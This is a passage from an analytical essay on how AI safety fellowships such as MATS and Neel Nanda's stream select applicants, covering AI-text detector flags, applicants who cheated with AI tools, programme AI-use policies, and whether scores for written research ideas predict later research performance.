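| Second writing sample | 307 | 11.7% |

MATS doesn't seem to have published the wording of the essay options. The two options on each track had similar shares of answers written with AI, so the track seems to matter more than the question.

Workload may explain part of the difference between tracks. MATS's totals for the two governance tracks imply that 234 of the 373 technical governance applicants also applied to policy and strategy, so they had at least two essays to write. Governance applicants may also have expected prose to count for more, and it did, because their rubric included analytical communication.

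### Why flagged applicants did worse

Pangram flagged 430 applicants' explanations of their top risks, and streams listed 5.1% of those applicants. It scored the explanations of another 1,546 as human, and streams listed 9.7% of them. The difference of 4.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In its summary, MATS says that reviewers implicitly penalise AI text. The figures can't establish that, as acknowledged in the detailed study. Reviewers may have recognised the style and marked it down, or the answers may have been worse.

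Flagged applicants may also have been weaker in other ways. Their average composite score was 1.47, compared with 1.69 for the others, so streams might have listed fewer of them even if nobody had used AI.

That can't easily explain the whole gap. Among 765 empirical applicants at the stream stage, Pangram's scores were almost unrelated to the composite (rank correlation −0.03) but still predicted mentors' lists slightly better than chance (AUC 0.552, interval 0.510 to 0.591).

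MATS could investigate why flagged answers scored lower by reducing a sample of flagged and unflagged answers to plain notes and asking mentors to grade the notes. If the flagged answers still scored lower, their ideas were probably worse. If the gap disappeared, mentors had probably been reacting to the writing.

In the full pool, the detector's AUC was 0.574. It was clearly a weaker predictor than the score for ranking AI risks, which MATS reports had an AUC of 0.646, though MATS calls the two comparable. Rejecting everyone with a flagged explanation would have removed 22% of these applicants, including about 22 of the 172 whom streams later listed.

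### Applicants who only edit their English

A flag for AI use doesn't show whether an applicant pasted the question into a model and submitted the reply, or worked out and wrote an argument themselves, then asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar. MATS warns that false positives are a particular risk for the second group, who are often not native English speakers.

The score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Only one of the 1,977 explanations scored between the extremes, so partial use of AI almost never produced an intermediate score.

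Pangram flagged only 7.1% of all first writing samples, which were presumably often older work. If it flagged nearly all the AI-written samples, it wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the human-written ones.

If the detector made mistakes at that rate on every kind of text, about 27% of the flagged risk explanations would be the applicants' own work, compared with about 7% of the flagged technical governance essays. The difference arises because AI use was much more common in the essays. The error rate could be higher for short answers, which may be harder to classify than writing samples.

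The risk of falsely flagging an applicant also grows with the number of texts checked. MATS checked an average of 2.4 per applicant. Even if Pangram misjudged only one human text in 100, more than 2% of the people who wrote everything themselves would have at least one text flagged. Before disqualifying someone, a programme should therefore ask for more evidence, such as a document's edit history or a short conversation about the answer.

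### The 24 people graded "Cheated"

MATS reports that it graded 24 people "Cheated" on the research-taste test for misusing AI tools, and that they averaged 64.2. That almost equals the average for applicants graded "Exceeds expectations" and is about ten points above the average for everyone the streams listed.

Streams showed interest in ten of the 24 applicants and listed three. If streams had treated these applicants like others with such high scores, they would have listed about 11 of them.

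The test score evidently doesn't distinguish candidates with excellent judgement from those who use a good AI model. The fictional setting doesn't prevent candidates from using AI, because anyone can paste the scenario into a chatbot.

It's less clear how well models do on the test in general. MATS doesn't explain how it caught the 24, and they may have attracted attention because their answers were suspiciously good. Applicants whose models gave mediocre answers may have gone unnoticed, in which case 64.2 is higher than what a model typically achieves.

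Undetected cheating would also distort the other grades. If MATS caught only half of the applicants who cheated, and the other half scored just as well, as many as 24 of the 55 people graded "Exceeds" could have had a model's help. The streams' choices don't show that mentors can recognise AI work either, because the mentors probably saw the grade.

MATS could learn more by having several current models take the test and mixing their answers in with the applicants' before marking. If the models alone averaged 64, a 64 from an unsupervised applicant would be very weak evidence of the applicant's own ability.

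Anthropic has published AI results for one of its hiring tests, which asks candidates to make a program run in as few machine cycles as possible. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* lists some of these results, including 2,164 cycles for Claude Opus 4 after many hours of computing. Anyone can check whether a candidate's program runs in fewer cycles. A research-taste test has no such measure, so comparing candidates with AI would depend on graders who disagree with one another.

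### What programmes allow

MATS's analysis recommended a more explicit policy on AI, on the grounds that it would deter use and be fairer. For the winter 2027 round, MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of the application unless a form or test permits it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify people. The rule doesn't specify whether correcting grammar counts as writing.

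Nanda took the opposite approach in his 2025 call for applicants. He strongly recommended using language models for coding, writing and learning about the field, and supplied a large file of papers and tutorials to paste into one. He held applicants responsible for the quality of the result and said he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to write their own first draft of application answers and then use Claude to refine it. They can't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says they can. One of the guide's examples of forbidden use is asking Claude to write the answers for an AI safety researcher job.

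The University of Cambridge bars postgraduate applicants from using AI in a personal statement, even to improve their English, but lets them use it to prepare a research proposal if they acknowledge the content it generated. This distinction makes sense if only the personal statement is meant to describe the applicant. Fellowship mentors use a proposal to judge the applicant, so Cambridge's policy doesn't settle what they should allow.

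Other institutions rely on disclosure. IASH, a humanities research institute at the University of Edinburgh, doesn't reject fellowship applications for disclosed AI use, but it may reject an application at any stage for inappropriate use that the applicant hid. It has found large numbers of invented citations in several recent applications and rejected those applications. A mentor can check for invented citations in minutes without an AI detector.

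Asking applicants to disclose AI use works only if they believe it won't count against them. Only a few per cent of applicants get places, so someone who used a model to tidy three sentences has a reason not to disclose it.

ERA's *About the Fellowship*, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and SPAR's advice to applicants state no rule on AI, though the application forms may. Because people reuse their answers, a paragraph edited with AI under one programme's rules could break another's. The blogger who applied to seven programmes found that most asked similar questions, and mostly copied polished answers from their MATS application.

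### Checking whose idea it is

The most direct check is to ask the applicant about the answer. For example, the *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, an open-source astrophysics project that mentors contributors, requires them to disclose AI use and lets the project disqualify anyone who can't explain the AI-generated code they submit.

A fellowship mentor can also change a detail of the proposed experiment and ask the applicant what would happen. But a poor reply doesn't prove cheating, since even successful applicants have had trouble discussing their own proposals in interviews.

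Fifteen-minute interviews with all 772 people whom Pangram flagged would take 193 hours. Mentors can save time by interviewing only the people they might accept, but then the check comes after the largest rounds of rejections.

ERA applicants first write short essays, and ERA invites about the top 20% to interview. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them submit model-written essays that rank in the top 200, the interviews might expose all 100. But another 100 people who wrote their own essays will already have lost their chance of an interview.

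ERA's timed, recorded answers make cheating more awkward but not impossible. Five minutes of speech is roughly 700 words, which a model can write in seconds. The blogger who described this round could also have recorded a second attempt. An applicant reading from a screen may sound unnatural, but the programme can't interrupt a recording with a question.

Open-source projects have tried screening people before they submit anything. Google's *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* reports a rise in low-quality proposals as AI spread. It recommends requiring applicants to join the project's chat channel and filtering out proposals from anyone who hasn't. A similar requirement in AI safety would favour people with spare time and existing contacts, which is already a weakness of these questions.

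### Does a ban test the wrong skill?

Nanda allows AI because he wants to know how well someone will do research with the tools they would use. Fellows work with language models every day, so an essay written without one is a poor sample of the work they would do. A ban also puts honest applicants at a disadvantage if programmes can't enforce it.

Anthropic moved some way towards this view in 2025. In February it asked job applicants not to use AI assistants, partly to assess their "non-AI-assisted communication skills" (Fortune, 2025). By July it was inviting them to polish their answers with Claude. But it still wanted to see people think unaided, and in 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reported that the ban on AI in live interviews remained.

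The reply to Nanda's argument is that working well with a model requires judgement that may not show in the finished text. A fellow has to choose among the model's suggestions and notice when an experiment can't answer the research question. If most applicants submitted lightly edited model answers, the answers would look alike and mentors would rely more on CVs and references. That would hurt applicants without papers, who have the most to gain from a written question.

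Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different tasks. Nanda asks for about 12 hours of original research, with a limit of 20, and looks for sensible decisions, evidence for and against a hypothesis, and scepticism about the results. An applicant who uses a model for this still has many choices to make, although fewer than in 2025 because models have improved. An applicant writing a 250-word proposal can leave nearly all of the choices to the model.

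A programme could allow AI in short answers too if it asked applicants to explain what they had changed. An invented applicant who used a model to plan the lie-detector study might add:

> The AI suggested testing the detector on five more models. I cut this to two, because four of the five came from the same family and would probably share the same weaknesses. I also lowered the suggested pass mark from 95% to 80%, because the original detector gets only 88% on the model it was built for.

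A mentor learns more about the applicant's judgement from this note than from the proposal. The applicant could also have a model write the note, so an interviewer would still need to ask about it.

Applicants who can pay for a stronger model also have an advantage when a programme allows AI. A programme can avoid this by giving everyone the same assistant and recording how they use it. MATS's coding test in autumn 2026 had a built-in assistant. One applicant, who joined OpenAI's stream, found it so frustrating that they spent much of the test floundering, so such a test may partly measure how well people cope with an unfamiliar tool.

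## From a written idea to completed research

Fellowships ask applicants for research ideas to find people who will do good research. Marks for those ideas are useful only if applicants with higher marks go on to do better research.

No programme seems to have published a direct comparison between applicants' marks for written ideas and their later research. There is related evidence on whether highly rated ideas turn into good papers, and on whether other parts of an application predict how well fellows do.

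### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues paid other researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the rest.

Each researcher chose preferred topics from a list of seven that included factuality and coding. Si and colleagues then assigned each researcher a random idea on one of those topics, so nobody could pick the idea that looked best. The researchers had three months and could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

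The 43 people who finished spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. Four or five reviewers then scored each project without knowing whether the idea came from a person or a model.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
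| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on every measure as written plans, and lower once the research was completed. The final gap could be due to chance, but the model's scores fell significantly more than the experts' did. Reviewers may be stricter about finished papers than about plans, which would explain why even the experts' ideas lost 0.6 points overall, but not why the model's ideas lost three times as much.

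Before the work began, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One called an idea's results "pretty hard to predict" and added that there might be no paper if the method failed. Once reviewers had results to read, they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the plans.

Some plans had also promised too much. Six of the model's 24 ideas called for people to judge the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer of one original plan had thought that its analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. Another plan relied on a dataset that didn't exist. A fellowship applicant can likewise impress a mentor by describing a study that nobody could finish in 12 weeks.

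Scores for the ideas were poor predictors of scores for the papers. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for the 19 expert ideas and −0.09 for the model's 24. With so few projects, the true correlation for the experts' ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Disagreement between reviewers also weakens the measured correlation. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as only 0.3.

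The study tested ideas, but fellowships select people. The researchers were carrying out ideas they hadn't come up with, and had to keep to the method even if early results were bad. A fellow can change direction, and often works on a project the mentor chose. A proposal could therefore be a fair guide to an applicant's judgement even if it is a poor guide to whether the proposed study would succeed.

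### Application records and mentors' ratings

MATS has better evidence about people, but not about their ideas. For three cohorts, it used application data to predict the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. The data were a coding-test score, education level, and counts of the skills and topics in which the applicant had basic, practical or expert experience. For the two later cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

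A statistical model fitted to a small group will explain some of the variation even if its predictors are useless. With n people and p predictors unrelated to the outcome, the model explains p/(n − 1) of the variation on average. The last column below gives that share, assuming that MATS entered the three levels of experience separately.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Variation explained | Expected from useless predictors |
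|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% |

Only the summer 2025 figure is clearly better than chance. MATS concludes that selecting from applications is fundamentally hard, and these numbers make it look harder than MATS suggests.

Reviewers' judgement seems to have helped a little. In a separate comparison, MATS found that the four reviewers' scores alone explained 16% and 18% of the variation in the two later cohorts. Counts that a language model took from applicants' CVs explained 5% and 6%, barely more than useless predictors would. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to its 2026 process, which also uses a language model to turn such evidence into fuller scores.

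None of these predictors is a grade for a research idea. The closest measure MATS has is reviewers' grades for the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentors' ratings and finds rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts of 72 to 98 fellows. Combined, the results suggest a correlation of about 0.13.

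That is discouraging for anyone who relies on written proposals, because these fellows already had a project and a mentor. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. But the reviewers may have valued different things than the mentors did. MATS suggests that a plan's promise for reducing AI risk, which the newest rubric may have emphasised, differs from skill in carrying out research.

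### What a mentor's rating measures

A mentor's rating is an imperfect record of a fellow's research because its four marks largely reflect one overall impression. In the MATS table, a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the marks, less than the 80% that the written conclusion allows for. If every pair of marks is equally correlated, that correlation is about 0.5 to 0.6.

The same mentor usually gives all four marks, so the figures can't show whether mentors mark people they like higher on everything or good researchers really are better at everything the marks cover.

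The ratings are also bunched together. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the middle half of each cohort's ratings is about 1.2 to 1.8 points wide on a ten-point scale. A slightly more generous mentor could move a fellow from the bottom quarter to the top one.

Publications depend less on one person's opinion, but they take time. Only 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had published when MATS did its analysis, compared with 80% of one group from the winter 2024–25 cohort. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for its predictive models. However, MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it, in one case only 21 people, so the models would probably do worse on new applicants.

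### What selection hides

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so range restriction weakens every one of these correlations. The size of the effect depends on how similar the admitted people are. Suppose a score has a correlation of r with performance among all applicants, and that its standard deviation among those admitted is k times as large as among everyone. If the programme selected people on that score alone, the correlation among fellows would be

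r′ = rk/√(1 − r² + r²k²)

If r and k are both 0.5, r′ is 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28. The score would explain 25% of the variation among applicants but only 8% among fellows.

Selecting on several qualities at once can completely hide how useful a score is. For example, a programme might have 25 applicants, one for each combination of marks from 1 to 5 for coding and judgement. It admits the six whose marks add up to at least 8. Mentors' later ratings depend on both qualities, with judgement counting twice as much as coding.

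Coding would have a correlation of 0.45 with those ratings among all 25 applicants, but exactly zero among the six fellows. Applicants with a 3 for coding needed a 5 for judgement to be admitted, while fellows with a 5 for coding averaged only 4 for judgement, so the differences in coding and judgement cancel out.

MATS may have encountered this with its coding test. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, MATS reports that in three cohorts the test predicted admission with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test in selection. However, either a useful or a useless test could produce those figures, and the same uncertainty would affect any score for written ideas.

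To find out, a programme would have to admit some people with low scores, perhaps by lottery among those near the cut-off. MATS is unlikely to do that, because its mentors are volunteers and it can't make them accept fellows they don't want. It could more easily follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare their later research with that of fellows who narrowly got one. But that comparison would also reflect what the fellowship taught the people who got in.

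### The 2026 research-taste score

These cohorts don't test the research-taste score from summer 2026. So far, the evidence on that score covers only which applicants mentors listed. The summer programme ended in August, but MATS doesn't seem to have published any ratings of its fellows since the May analysis.

Even with complete ratings, one cohort might be too small to answer the question. Streams listed 103 people who had taken the test. If those people received offers at the same rate as everyone else on the lists, about 69 of them did. A group that size would reliably reveal a correlation only if it were about 0.33 or higher, and after so much filtering it would probably be weaker. MATS would probably need data from several cohorts.

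### Nanda's research task

Mentors can avoid some of this guesswork by having applicants carry out an idea before they are admitted. Nanda does this with his 12-to-20-hour task, in which applicants work on an interpretability problem of their choice. In his August 2025 call, he also allowed up to two hours for a summary and didn't count general reading done beforehand. Applicants could submit research they had already done, but he judged it by a higher standard.

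Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. His published criteria are clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. He defines taste as choosing an interesting problem and making good decisions while working on it.

The task largely replaces the interviews used in other streams. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda said that his process was "heavily based on a work task" and had no interviews.

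About 32 people then enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase, which consists of three weeks of part-time learning and small projects and a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight of them for the main fellowship, based largely on the sprint. Admitting four times as many people as he can keep suggests that he doesn't fully trust the first task, and he has called his assessment of applicants "super noisy".

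The latest round with public dates was for summer 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) listed an application deadline of 23 December 2025, an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March for about 32 people, and a 12-week research phase from 1 June for about eight. MATS generally banned language models but made an exception for tests that allowed them, so Nanda could still permit their use.

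Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little earlier experience of interpretability, and he reports that all his recent fellows have published a paper at a leading conference. So the process can find capable people whose CVs don't show it. It's harder to say how much of their success comes from good selection, because he also supervised their work and nobody knows what the applicants he rejected would have done with the same help.

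### Astra's five-hour assessment

Astra's empirical applicants had only five hours to run experiments on a set topic and prepare a presentation. Setting the topic makes results easier to compare and reduces the advantage of knowing which problems a mentor likes, but the assessment then can't show whether someone would choose a good problem without help. In five hours, an applicant can probably test one idea properly and abandon it for another, but has little time to recover from a technical fault such as a model that won't load. Someone who has run similar experiments before may have an extra hour or two for the research question.

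In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's joint MATS stream also set a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* lists six people to whom the stream made offers after the task and 80 whom it rejected. Those with offers averaged 31.8 on the task, compared with 22.2 for those rejected. Their composite scores were much closer, averaging 2.87 and 2.72. With only six offers, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that mentors pay close attention to completed work when they have it.

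### Nanda's trainees in the general round

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the results of 23 people from Nanda's training programme who also went through MATS's general selection for summer 2026.

| Nanda's trainees | People | Average composite | Listed by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the rubric stage | 9 | 2.87 | 5 |
| Failed the rubric stage | 14 | 2.12 | 8 |

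Streams listed 56% of those who passed and 57% of those who failed. They listed none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed and had no special route forward, but very few mentors considered those applicants.

The obvious explanation is that mentors had seen the trainees do research and learned more from that than from the rubric score. But Nanda runs a separate process and may have listed the eight himself. If so, the result shows only that he kept trusting his own judgement of people he had already chosen.

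Nanda may not account for all of them. He takes about eight people, but streams listed 13 of his trainees in total, so either he listed more people than he could take or other mentors wanted some of them. The second explanation is plausible because MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes a mentor and former fellow of Nanda's who interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with.

MATS concludes that its composite "correctly identified" the 14 as below the bar, but that means only that they had low composite scores. To find out whether the composite undervalued them, MATS would need to know which streams listed them and how well they did over the summer.

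### What a mentor learns from finished work

Suppose an applicant carries out the lie-detector study, which tests whether a detector built from one model works on another. The written plan defines success as 80% accuracy. Three hours into the work, the detector scores 90%.

The applicant then notices that the false statements in the dataset are longer than the true ones. Guessing from length alone scores 88%. On 200 new statements of matched length, the detector scores 55%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so it may be no better than chance. The applicant drops the original claim, reports the flaw in the dataset and uses the remaining time to check whether the detector still works on the model it was built for.

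Another applicant with the same plan might have stopped at 90% and reported success. A mentor who read only their proposals would have scored the two applicants equally. The mentor could tell from the finished work which applicant looks for reasons to doubt a good result and drops an idea when the evidence contradicts it.

Mentors still have to avoid rewarding luck. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for finished projects often depended heavily on whether the method had worked. With 12 hours to work, one applicant may happen to pick a question with a clear answer, while an equally good applicant picks one that needs a month. Nanda's criteria help somewhat, since applicants get credit for evidence against a hypothesis. But he will probably learn less from a sensible idea that fails for an uninteresting reason than from one that works.

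Applicants could keep a log of their decisions, noting every few hours what they had found and what they planned to do next. The mentor could then grade those decisions separately from the result. A log also makes it easier to spot someone who tried 20 analyses and reported only the one that worked.

### The cost to applicants

Nanda's task takes about 14 to 22 hours, including the summary, and most of that time goes toward applying to a single mentor. The autumn 2026 applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* spent about as long writing applications to nine streams.

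Nanda says he designed the task to be worth doing even for people he rejects, and some of them have told him they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career. Rejected applicants who felt they had wasted a weekend are less likely to write to him. In summer 2025, five people who didn't continue after the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

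However, a student on holiday can find 20 free hours much more easily than a parent with a full-time job, and the sprint requires two full-time weeks. Most events in the exploration phase take place between 5pm and 8pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. A task meant to help people without impressive CVs may therefore exclude some of them for lack of time.

Paying applicants would help. MATS invites shortlisted applicants for its Residency, a separate programme, to an interview or a paid work test. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour, plus a bonus for finishing. At that hourly rate, a five-hour task for all 519 people in whom MATS streams showed interest in summer 2026 would have cost about $52,000. That is less than three of the $19,200 stipends MATS gives winter 2027 fellows.

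Marking would be harder to organise than to fund. Spending half an hour on each of 519 projects would take about 260 hours, or less than three hours for each of the roughly 100 mentors. If all 804 people at the stream stage had done a 12-hour task instead, they would have spent over 9,600 hours on it, and most would still not have got a place. Using written answers to choose who does a practical task makes more sense than giving one to everybody.

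A programme could also ask for a small pilot alongside a written proposal. In two hours, an applicant could check that the dataset exists, run the simplest comparison and say how the plan changed as a result. Such a pilot would have revealed the missing dataset in Si and colleagues' study before anyone spent 100 hours on the idea.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that practical tasks predict later research better than written answers do. Nanda's exploration phase would be a good place to test this, because he sees sprint results from about 24 people in each round whom he doesn't keep, which reduces range restriction. He could have someone who hadn't seen the original applications grade the sprints, then compare those grades with the marks for the 12-hour task. If he also collected a short written proposal before the task began, he could compare how well the proposal and the task predict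 sprint grades. With one round of 32 people, he could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more, but four rounds would lower that threshold to about 0.25.
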